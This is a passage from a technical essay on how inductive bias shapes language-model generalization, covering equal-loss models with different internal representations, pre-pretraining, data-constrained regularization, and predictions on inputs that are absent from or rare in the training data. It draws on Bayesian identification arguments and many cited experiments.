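Switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised Llama's average task loss by 0.74, while switching architectures changed it by at most 0.16. The two architectures' losses on their own training corpora were the same to two decimal places.

The differences on some individual datasets were larger than the averages. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower than Llama's, but its loss on The Pile UC was 0.13 higher. A smaller pair of models, with about 366 million parameters each, differed in the same directions. Two pairs are too few to rule out chance, but architecture may affect how models handle text from outside the training corpus even when it makes no difference on text from that corpus.

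These results are also limited because the models are small by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. A loss averaged over many passages can also hide that one model does better on some kinds of text and worse on others.

The more basic problem is that Llama and Mamba may have nearly the same inductive bias, a possibility Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise. Two learners who start from the previous section's Beta(20,80) prior agree before the first coin flip, so their agreement isn't evidence that data has overridden their prior. The experiment shows that switching between these two architectures has little effect, but it doesn't test a learner with a very different bias.

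They also mention two changes that may move the curves. Some published models deviated from the usual line, possibly because they use the same weights to read and predict tokens. Earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues found that gradually adding layers during training, copied from a smaller version of the model, considerably changes how language-modeling performance translates into task accuracy.

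### Equal loss, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for such differences directly. They trained masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. The training text was artificial, so they could calculate the true probability of each hidden token and the lowest possible loss. One dataset came from a randomly generated grammar, another from a hidden Markov model (a simple process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens), and a third from the OPT language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

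After pretraining, they tested what each network had learned by freezing it and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activations. On the grammar dataset, for instance, the probe had to identify the grammatical symbol behind part of a sentence.

In one comparison, two transformers had the same architecture and 235 million parameters. One trained normally. The other had an additional objective designed to spoil its usefulness for later tasks without raising its loss. The third entry is a hypothetical lookup table whose internal representation is simply the list of correct probabilities:

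| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. A model can therefore predict perfectly without having the representations that made the normal transformer useful.

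Liu and colleagues also found that probe accuracy kept improving after the pretraining loss had leveled off, and that larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss. The gap was 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT data.

They attribute these differences to a preference for flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. The trace is related to the learning coefficient, which instead measures how volume shrinks with the loss. In another comparison on the grammar data, the trace was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the adversarial one.

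SGD can keep moving the parameters toward flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling. Even a perfect model can't fully predict text, so each batch still pushes the parameters in a random direction. At the lowest possible loss, these pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Liu and colleagues proved that, with a very small learning rate, the pushes together make the parameters drift slowly along the set of best solutions toward flatter ones. They assumed that these solutions form a smooth, connected surface.

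A small example with brackets shows why flatness might help. The training sentences contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can predict the hidden bracket perfectly by counting both kinds, or by combining many random features without learning the count. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer transformer, the flattest solution uses the count and can transfer it to the task of computing the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

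The bias Liu and colleagues found can act even when training data is plentiful. It selects among networks that all predict new text from the same source equally well, and longer training gives it more time to act. In ordinary supervised learning, a good bias helps close the gap between error on training examples and error on new ones, but Liu and colleagues note that this gap is usually small in language-model pretraining.

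The probe results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured the probabilities that Llama and Mamba models assign to text. The probes measured how easily a new classifier could use a model's internal activations. Two networks can give the same probabilities and still store the underlying information in different forms.

The two sets of models were also at different distances from the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues saw the clearest differences in the saturation regime, where a model's predictions almost exactly match the true probabilities. They considered this regime computationally out of reach for real large-scale text. When models are further from the lowest possible loss, one with a lower loss has usually learned more, which may outweigh differences in how the models represent what they know. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used conventional training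 methods, while the adversarial objective was meant to create a difference.

In the grammar and hidden Markov experiments, the probes used sentences from the same distribution as pretraining. So even on well-covered inputs, bias can affect a network's representations and what it can learn next. The restricted claim still holds in these experiments if "behavior" means only the probabilities a model outputs.

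### Inductive bias as a saving in data

Comparing models at equal loss doesn't show how much data each needed to reach that loss, and an inductive bias that fits the world can reduce that amount.

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried to give a neural network a useful bias in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They started from a Bayesian prior over simple formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules for which strings of symbols they allow. They sampled many languages from this prior and used meta-learning to adjust the network's starting parameters until it could learn each new language from few examples. This process, which they call inductive bias distillation, transfers an approximation of the prior into the starting parameters. The resulting network could learn formal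 patterns from little data, as a Bayesian model can, and could still train on ordinary English sentences like any other network.

Pre-pretraining is a simpler way to do something similar. It trains a language model briefly on a formal language before normal pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested languages made of matching brackets, which resemble how English phrases nest inside one another. The most effective was k-Shuffle Dyck, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one but pairs of different kinds may cross, as in ([)].

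The first experiments used models with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of English. Pre-pretraining them on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language, lowered the final loss more than adding the same amount of English did. A model with one billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach its final loss with normal training, but only 1.10 billion in total to reach the same loss with pre-pretraining. That is 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

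The effect on the model's English depended on the content of the artificial text. Random strings of numbers made the model worse at English, as did a language in which the second half of each string copies the first. Hu and colleagues also generated text that matched the bracket language's statistics over one, two or three consecutive tokens but didn't follow its rule. These versions helped less than the bracket language itself, though those that matched longer sequences did better than the others.

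Loss on English fell at first as the researchers increased the amount of bracket text in pre-pretraining, but rose again when they used too much. Pre-pretraining also improved average accuracy on a test of English grammar, although accuracy fell on some constructions.

Pretraining on English didn't erase what the network had learned from the bracket language. Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads (the units that compare tokens with one another) that mattered most for the bracket language. After the English training, the network performed much better with only those heads than with an equal number chosen at random.

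The 33% saving is less reliable than it appears, because the billion-parameter result came from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the method with six natural languages, two tokenizers, three model sizes and three random seeds per setup. In the smallest models, the method improved performance in English with all three seeds in seven of eight setups. In the other five languages, it improved performance with all three seeds in only 13 of 40 setups, worsened it with all three in 6, and gave mixed results in 21.

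Riazhskykh and colleagues trained on about 655 million tokens of natural text, or 0.7 to 2.6 tokens per parameter. The usual ratio is 20, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether the saving persists in a full-length run. They also found no stable relationship between how many crossing grammatical links a language has and how much it benefits from k-Shuffle Dyck, though they had expected languages with many such links to benefit most.

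*Logic Before Language* (2026) followed pre-pretraining through a longer run, in which models trained first on formal logical derivations and then on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Differences between the layers persisted throughout the second stage. Like the surviving attention heads, these differences are inside the network and don't by themselves show that its predictions stayed different.

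Architecture can also reduce how much data a model needs. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the choice affects how performance improves with scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared 8-billion-parameter Llama models with and without Canon layers over a trillion tokens of training. Canon layers are small additions that mix each token's internal representation with those of the few tokens just before it. The model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the standard model's final accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

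Savings like this often shrink once researchers tune the baseline properly, as *Physics of Language Models* warns. Its comparison used the better of two learning rates for each architecture. The saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes, though three sizes are too few to establish a general law. Llama and Mamba reached equal losses after equal numbers of tokens, so a large change in architecture doesn't necessarily save data.

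### Does the saving fade in longer runs?

A better inductive bias could save a fixed number of tokens or a constant fraction of the training data. Hu and colleagues saved 0.53 billion tokens, or 33%. In a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the saving would be 0.04% if the number of tokens saved were fixed, and about 460 billion tokens if it stayed at 33%.

The Bayesian inequality in the previous section seems to favor a head start, because a hypothesis's prior penalty is a fixed total. But researchers usually find that loss falls with the number of training tokens D approximately as

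L(D) = E + A / D^α

E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets. If a better inductive bias lowers A but leaves E and α unchanged, the model needs the same fraction less data at every scale. With α = 0.24, close to the values Kim and colleagues estimated, lowering A by about 9% reduces the data needed by a third.

The two accounts are compatible if the best hypothesis changes as data accumulates. The inequality compares a learner to one fixed hypothesis, but a language model keeps learning rarer patterns during training. Once it has learned the common ones, most of the remaining avoidable loss comes from patterns with fewer examples, where bias can still help. The prior's effect would then fade for one pattern after another while the percentage saving stayed roughly constant. This is a plausible explanation of the Canon result, but the experiment did not test it.

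### When fresh text runs short

Developers may not always have enough new text for single-epoch training. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation developers use for pretraining quadruples. They therefore studied models trained on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on computation.

With standard settings, making several passes over the same text or using larger models eventually raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned its learning rate and number of passes.

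Much stronger weight decay prevented this. Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters slightly toward zero at every step, so it acts roughly like a prior in favor of small parameters. The two largest models did best at a strength of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With weight decay tuned, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues estimated that it would approach 3.43 as model size increased without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best model under standard settings.

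They estimated that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach 3.43. This factor depends on extrapolating to infinitely large models, but the best model they trained already did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much data.

A stronger prior helps here, probably because training repeatedly on the same text is like counting every coin flip 100 times, as the learner in the previous section did. Repeated passes add no new evidence, but each one pushes the parameters further toward fitting that text. Stronger weight decay counteracts this push.

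These models are also much closer to the situation Hubinger described. The largest had seven parameters for every token of text, so fitting the training data well didn't ensure good predictions on new data. Inductive bias made a large difference, as his argument implies. But with well-tuned weight decay, the loss didn't rise and then fall again as models grew. This agrees with theoretical results on regression and with samsamoa's point that better regularization removes the rise.

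Kim and colleagues improved the result further with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained from different random seeds. Combining ensembles with tuned weight decay lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. For the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the equivalent figure was 3.75 times as much data. One explanation they cite is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separate runs learn different ones.

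A single small model could keep most of the benefit of ensembling. With tuned weight decay, a model of 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57. A new model of the same size, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, reached 3.36. Both models ultimately relied on the same 200 million tokens of real text, so the architecture and the data allowed a better solution than ordinary training had found.

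Diffusion language models seemed to offer another way to learn more from repeated text. Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict tokens from left to right. Diffusion models learn to restore tokens hidden at random positions in a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones when trained on the same data many times.

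Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tried to find the source of this advantage. They trained models with about 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. The ordinary autoregressive model began to overfit after about 28 passes. When they randomly hid some of its input tokens but still trained it to predict the next token, its results were almost identical to the diffusion model's.

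Other forms of regularization worked better still. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% for the ordinary autoregressive model and 48.1% for the diffusion model. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the autoregressive model to 50.0%. Randomly switching off 10% of the units in its feed-forward layers during training, a technique called dropout, brought it to 51.3%. Most of diffusion's advantage in this experiment thus came from randomly hiding tokens, and an autoregressive model could gain at least as much from other regularization.

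Inductive bias seems to matter again when text is scarce, but the pretraining experiments used far less text than the largest models are trained on. Kim and colleagues tested between 200 million and 1.6 billion distinct tokens, and over that range their three recipes improved at nearly the same rate and appeared to approach similar minimum losses. If this continues, the better recipes will save a constant fraction of the data at any scale. They describe the fits as noisy, and extending them to a trillion tokens means extrapolating by a factor of more than 600.

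Kim and colleagues also tested repetition and ensembles by further training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of ensembles and repetition, because the model with more data used the original training settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger weight decay did not help here, although it had helped a lot in pretraining from scratch.

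## Inputs the training data never contains

In the previous section's experiments, inductive bias affected how much data a model needed and how it represented what it learned, but new text from the same source still improved its predictions. No amount of text from a source can test a model on inputs that the source never produces. A Bayesian learner still has expectations about such inputs, and a short derivation shows where they come from.

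### How data affects untested behavior

Let f stand for a model's behavior on covered inputs and g for its behavior on uncovered ones. Each hypothesis specifies both, so the prior is a joint distribution, which splits into p(f) × p(g | f). The training data contains only covered inputs, so its likelihood depends on f alone:

p(f, g | data) ∝ p(data | f) p(f) p(g | f)

The posterior for f by itself is proportional to p(data | f) p(f). Dividing by it leaves

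p(g | f, data) = p(g | f)

For a learner who already knows f, then, the data adds nothing about g. In practice f is uncertain, and averaging over that uncertainty gives

p(g | data) = ∫ p(g | f) p(f | data) df

Data enters this formula only through p(f | data), which concentrates on the true f as data accumulates. If p(g | f) changes smoothly near the true f, the learner's beliefs about g converge to p(g | f) at the true f, which is the conditional prior it held before seeing any data.

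Two coins make this concrete. Coin A lands heads 70% of the time, and three learners watch someone flip it. Nobody ever flips coin B. For each coin taken alone, all three learners start by giving equal weight to every possible probability of heads. They differ only in how they think the coins are related. If exactly 70% of coin A's flips are heads, their estimates of the probability that coin B lands heads are:

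| Assumption about coin B | Before any flips | After 10 flips of A | After 1,000 flips of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% likely to match A, otherwise unrelated | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Mirror image of A, with heads and tails swapped | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The learners agree about coin A throughout. They also agree about coin B at first, but they disagree more as data arrives, which is the reverse of prior washout. The learner who thought a match was 90% likely still thinks so after 1,000 flips of coin A, because "match" and "unrelated" predict the same results for that coin.

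Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the general rule. A parameter is identified if different values always imply different distributions of data. Given the identified parameters, the prior and posterior for everything else are the same, so data can inform an unidentified parameter only if the prior makes it depend on an identified one. This is how the mirror-image learner eventually becomes certain that coin B lands heads 30% of the time without having seen it flipped. Florens and Simoni call identification that depends on such a rigid prior "completely artificial" in ordinary parametric models.

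A lookup table with a separate entry for every input would behave like the learner who considers the coins unrelated. A neural network instead uses the same weights for every input, so a change that improves its predictions on inputs the training data covers usually also alters its predictions on inputs the data doesn't cover. Training data can therefore strongly affect off-distribution behavior, but the network's inductive bias determines how.

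The formula is also consistent with the earlier result that more data can favor the solution with the lower learning coefficient when two solutions fit equally well. As p(f | data) narrows, weight can shift from one solution's g to the other's, even though neither g is ever tested on the training data.

Ordinary generalization fits the same formula. Almost every long sentence that a user types is new, so g determines the model's response until the data includes something that bears on that sentence. If the sentence resembles the training text, more text from the same source will eventually correct a bad conditional prior, but it will never do so for an off-distribution input.

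### Partial identification

Econometricians have long studied this problem, because economic data often can't determine the quantity they want to know. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution. But he warned that such a model always contains some quantity whose prior and posterior are identical. For the learner who thought the coins probably matched, that quantity is whether they match.

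Often the data rules out some answers without settling on one, which econometricians call partial identification. Suppose that 60% of the people in a large poll answer a question, and half of those say yes. The share of yes among everyone is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × m

where m is the unknown share among the people who didn't answer. The total could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Polling more people doesn't narrow this range if 40% of them still refuse.

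A Bayesian can nevertheless report a narrower range. If the prior gives every value of m equal weight, a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 31% to 69%. A Beta(50,50) prior for m, which puts most of its weight near one half, narrows the interval to about 46% to 54%. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

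Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, study models whose identified part has finitely many parameters. They show that, with large samples, the most compact Bayesian credible sets leave out some values the data can't exclude, whereas frequentist confidence sets include all of those values and extend slightly beyond them. They recommend reporting the estimated range of those values, and information about the conditional prior, alongside any Bayesian interval. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be to train several models to the same loss and report how much they differ on inputs the training data doesn't cover.

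Stronger assumptions can close the gap. For example, assuming that people who refuse to answer hold the same views as those who do gives a total of 50%. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) cautions that such assumptions need a solid rationale, and more answers from people willing to respond can't provide one. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* concludes that a badly chosen prior is more worrying in partially identified models than in fully identified ones, because its effect doesn't disappear with more data.

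### Impossible prompts for a language model

An autoregressive language model gives next-token probabilities for every prefix, or beginning of a text. Multiplying them along a text gives the probability of the whole, but the probabilities of whole texts don't always determine the next-token probabilities. If the source of the training data never produces a certain prefix, its distribution over whole texts is compatible with any probabilities for the token that follows. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this functional non-identifiability. Only a source that gives every finite prefix a positive probability is sure to avoid it.

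The loss doesn't determine what a model predicts after a prefix that has zero probability under the training distribution, because those predictions have zero weight in the KL divergence. Training pushes the model to give the prefix itself a low probability, but it puts no direct pressure on how the model continues the prefix if a user supplies it.

Deep learning theory has mostly studied the interpolation regime, in which a network reaches the lowest possible training loss and the question is how well it predicts new examples from the same source. Reizinger and colleagues argue that theorists should instead study language models in the saturation regime, where loss on new examples is also at its minimum but several different models reach that minimum. Test loss can't distinguish these models, so researchers have to measure other properties, such as how the models respond to prompts from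 outside the training distribution.

Liu and colleagues, who coined the term, doubted that large models trained on real text could reach this regime. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters use the term loosely for models that are only close to the minimum. But the argument about impossible prefixes holds throughout training, so it doesn't require saturation. Models that are only close to the minimum can also differ on prompts that the source produces very rarely, which the next section covers.

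### Keeping one rule after another is broken

To see how models behave on inputs absent from training, Reizinger and colleagues trained small five-layer transformers on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey two rules. They contain equally many a's and b's, and an a never follows a b. The training set contained all 128 such strings up to 256 letters long, and the models went through it 50,000 times.

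The researchers then gave the models all 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Only five of these can begin a legal string, so the other 251 have zero probability in the training distribution. The shorter prompt abaa, for example, already has its letters in the wrong order, but a model can still equalize the counts by adding bb. When a model follows the counting rule in this way, Reizinger and colleagues call it rule extrapolation.

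Over 20 random seeds, the ordinary models did so for 43.7% of the impossible prompts on average. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with an additional loss on the completions of impossible prompts. "Adversarial" models learned to leave the counts unequal by one, and "oracle" models learned to make them equal:

| Training | Loss on legal strings | Completions with equal counts | Range |
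|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The three kinds of model had nearly the same loss on legal strings, so we can't tell from that loss how a model treats impossible prompts. The adversarial and oracle models treated those prompts differently because their training data included completions of them. These results show that transformers can behave nearly the same on legal strings and very differently on impossible prompts, but they don't show that a different inductive bias would have produced either result.

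The ordinary models are better evidence about inductive bias. Their training data contained no impossible prompts, so the loss did not depend on how they completed them, yet they often kept the counts equal. How often they did so varied between models, from about a third of prompts to nearly two-thirds. All of them learned from the same strings, so random choices in training were enough to change g substantially.

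Reizinger and colleagues put chance performance at zero, based on untrained networks. But a model that always ended the text immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's. The transformers' 43.7% is higher than this baseline but less impressive than it is against zero, and part of it may come from ending the text on prompts that needed no further letters.

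### Differences between architectures

If inductive bias decides how a model completes impossible prompts, changing the architecture should change the completions. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested this on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. Besides transformers and Mamba, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that updates a memory after every token, and xLSTMs, a recent extension of them. Every impossible prompt broke one rule, and the researchers measured how often the whole string still obeyed the other. The "chance" column gives the score of a model that picks every token at random:

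| Language | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's before a's, even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket, properly nested | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
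| Two kinds of bracket, paired but free to cross | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The clearest comparisons are aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because all four architectures followed both rules perfectly on legal prompts and differed only off-distribution. Lower loss can't explain the transformer's lead. With 128 equally likely strings, and counting padding tokens, the lowest possible loss for aⁿbⁿ is about 0.019. The LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba reached it to three decimal places, while the transformer's loss was 0.022.

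In the two languages that require an even number of a's, transformers often broke the rules on legal prompts as well, so they hadn't fully learned the rule they were supposed to extrapolate. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because transformers have known difficulties with parity (telling odd counts from even ones). Making the transformer larger didn't help noticeably.

The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers used only five seeds and reported each model's highest accuracy during training. They also counted only completions that the model ended itself, and always chose the most probable next token. When they instead sampled tokens from the model's probabilities, the LSTM seemed to do best. Some scores are also close to simple baselines. A linear model that ended every aⁿbⁿ prompt immediately scored 27.5%, about two points below Mamba.

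Still, the gap of 36 percentage points between transformers and Mamba on aⁿbⁿ shows that their inductive biases differed in this experiment, even though both followed the rules perfectly on legal prompts. The Llama and Mamba comparison in the previous section left open whether the two architectures have similar biases. This experiment used tiny networks trained on artificial strings, so it can't show how large the difference is in practical language models.

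The models also followed one rule of aⁿbⁿ more reliably than the other. When completing impossible prompts, all four architectures always put a's before b's in the text they added, but they made the total counts equal much less often. During training, the transformer first shifted probability to strings with the letters in the right order, and only later narrowed this down to strings with equal counts. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this order of learning to a preference for simpler rules, since ordering is easier to describe than counting.

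They also considered how an ideal model should complete an impossible prompt. They propose a Bayesian learner that gives more prior weight to explanations with shorter programs, updates on the training data, and then completes the prompt without updating further. They note that its completions still depend on the prior even with infinite training data, as the formula for g implies.

Solomonoff induction, the idealized learner they adapted, doesn't have this problem. It is a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible programs. It treats training and testing as one long sequence and updates throughout, so its predictions converge to the truth as long as every program has some prior weight.

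### An error bound that holds when the inputs change

A related result seems to limit how much inductive bias can matter off-distribution. In *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Lucius Bushnaq derives a bound on the total prediction error of a Bayesian neural network. Unlike Wilson's bound in the first section, it doesn't require the inputs to come from a single source. The bound would still apply if a network saw only outdoor photographs of animals for a long time and then only indoor ones.

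In Bushnaq's setup, the learner receives an input, predicts a yes-or-no label, sees the correct label and updates before the next input arrives. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of labels is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct label. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, that product equals the average probability that the parameter settings give to the sequence, weighted by the prior. The average is at least as large as the contribution from any group of settings.

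Now take one good predictor, h, and group together all the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of h's on every possible input. If this group fills a fraction v of the prior's volume, then after n labels

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of h + nε + log₂(1/v)

The last term is the description length of h, the number of bits needed to specify the group. A group that fills a millionth of the volume has a description length of about 20 bits. This extends the inequality from the section on prior washout to continuous parameters. The corresponding term there was log[1/P(h)]. Bushnaq proves the extension for two possible labels and expects it to carry over to next-token prediction.

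The bound still holds when the inputs change, because the learner keeps updating on the correct labels. It may predict badly when indoor photographs first appear, but each label shifts weight from the settings that predicted it badly to those close to h. Whatever inputs come next, the total excess loss can't exceed the description length plus the small allowance nε.

This guarantee depends on the updates. Suppose that coin B, which also lands heads 70% of the time, finally comes into play for the learner who considered the coins unrelated. The learner's excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true figure, is about:

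| | After 1,000 flips of B | After a million flips of B |
|---|---|---|
| If it keeps updating | 4 bits | 9 bits |
| If it stops updating | 119 bits | 119,000 bits |

Even a trillion earlier flips of coin A would not change either row. A learner that stops updating repeats the same mistake on every flip, so its total loss grows without limit. The proof also fails for this learner, because the product of its predictions no longer equals the average over parameter settings.

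Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before people use it, so the bound gives no such guarantee for a deployed model. The model also often receives no correct answers to learn from. Developers can collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train the model further on them, which is closer to Bushnaq's setup, but the training data then covers those inputs.

A frozen model can also adapt to earlier text in its prompt. This might reduce its errors in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee this, because how a model adapts to an unfamiliar prompt is part of g.

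So the bound is consistent with the result about conditional priors. Until the learner gets the first correct label for a new kind of input, its prediction still comes from p(g | f). The bound also depends on the prior, because a learner whose prior gives little volume to good predictors can make more errors before it has to improve.

That allowance could be very large for a real network. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, and it requires a close match only on average over text. Bushnaq's bound requires a match on every possible input, which even fewer parameter settings achieve. If the estimate is right, using Pythia 31M as h would allow one extra bit of loss on each of more than a billion tokens, though learning the original training text would use up some of that allowance.

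The true allowance may be smaller, because the estimate is probably too high and another predictor might have a shorter description. Bushnaq does not settle how much longer a predictor's description must be for it to work on all inputs instead of only those from the training distribution.

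## Inputs the training data contains only rarely

Most unusual inputs do appear in the training data, but rarely. A pattern may occur a few thousand times among trillions of tokens, which provides some evidence about it. Whether that evidence is enough to override the learner's prior depends on how strongly the prior favors a different generalization.

### How many examples it takes

Suppose a Bayesian learner compares two hypotheses that make the same predictions on almost all text. They differ only on a fraction q of the training examples, the relevant ones. On each of these, the right hypothesis gains δ bits on average, meaning that the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages δ. The prior favors the wrong hypothesis by k bits, or 2^k to 1. After n examples,

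log₂ (posterior odds for the right hypothesis) ≈ nqδ − k

The data outweighs the prior once nqδ exceeds k, where n is the number of training examples, q is the fraction of them that are relevant, δ is the average number of bits of evidence each relevant example gives for the right hypothesis, and k is the number of bits by which the prior disfavors that hypothesis. With n = 10¹², k = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, 2,000 relevant examples are enough to cancel the prior, even though 1,000 bits means odds of about 10³⁰¹ to 1 against the right hypothesis. Those 2,000 examples correspond to q = 2 × 10⁻⁹.

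The absolute number of relevant examples decides the outcome, whatever their share of the data. With the same k and δ:

| Training examples | Relevant share | Relevant examples | Evidence for the right hypothesis | Hypothesis favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 | 2,000 bits | Right |
| 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4,000 | 2,000 bits | Right |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 500 bits | Wrong |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 500 bits | Wrong |

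The number of examples needed also depends on how sharply the hypotheses disagree. If the right one gives the next token a probability of 1 and the wrong one gives it a probability of one in a thousand, each example provides about 10 bits of evidence, and about 100 examples are enough. The free-energy threshold from the section on prior washout has the same form, with Δλ log n in place of k.

At the break-even point in the first example, the hypotheses' average losses differ by only qδ, or 10⁻⁹ bits per example, which is too small for any ordinary measurement of test loss to detect.

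This calculation is idealized, and training by gradient descent may need more examples. One reason, covered in the section on prior washout, is the difficulty of finding a path from one solution to another. Another is that rare examples have little effect on each update. If each token counts as an example, a q of 2 × 10⁻⁹ means one relevant token in every 500 million. With batches of 4 million tokens, only about one batch in 125 contains such a token, and the token's loss has a weight of one four-millionth in that batch's average. Updates on other text may then undo what the network learned from it. The network may also lack the capacity to represent the exception.

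We don't know k for real language models. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M is of the probability of a whole network, and we can't tell from it how strongly the prior favors one behavior over another.

### What counts as a relevant example

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how much new text repeats training text word for word. They searched the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, for every token sequence in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date. Only 5% of two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, compared with 98% of ten-token sequences and practically all 100-token sequences. The longest match ending at a given token averaged 4.74 tokens.

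Text held out from the Pile overlapped much more. A quarter of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% appeared there in full, which Merrill and his coauthors attribute to duplicates. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. At half the positions in the test text, the longest match between the preceding words and the remaining training data was then no more than about six tokens. A model that predicted each token from the longest match alone was right 47% of the time.

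Single words are less likely to be missing from the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that training sets of 60 billion tokens contained 99.99% of the vocabulary in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Exact matching also misses near-copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a sentence reprinted with a curly quotation mark or a different line break is a different sequence of tokens. The number of exact copies is therefore only a lower bound on how often a model was trained on a sentence.

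An example counts toward the threshold, however, if it separates the competing hypotheses, even if it shares no wording with the new text. Suppose one hypothesis is that an English verb agrees with its subject, and the other is that it agrees with the nearest noun. "The key to the cabinet is missing" fits both, but "The keys to the cabinet are missing" fits only the first, so it is evidence about every sentence of this kind. The training data can therefore cover a new sentence about violins in a case very well, even if the two have no phrases in common.

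A text can appear many times in the training data and still cover few kinds of input. The Pile contains about 45,000 copies of one 64-token passage from the Apache software license. These copies give a model ample evidence about the license's wording but hardly any about other legal questions.

How much a model can infer about one fact from others depends on the kind of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes a distinction by Kalai and Vempala between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe. Other sums are evidence for the answer to 4,817 + 2,956, but nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

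### Nearly equal loss, different answers

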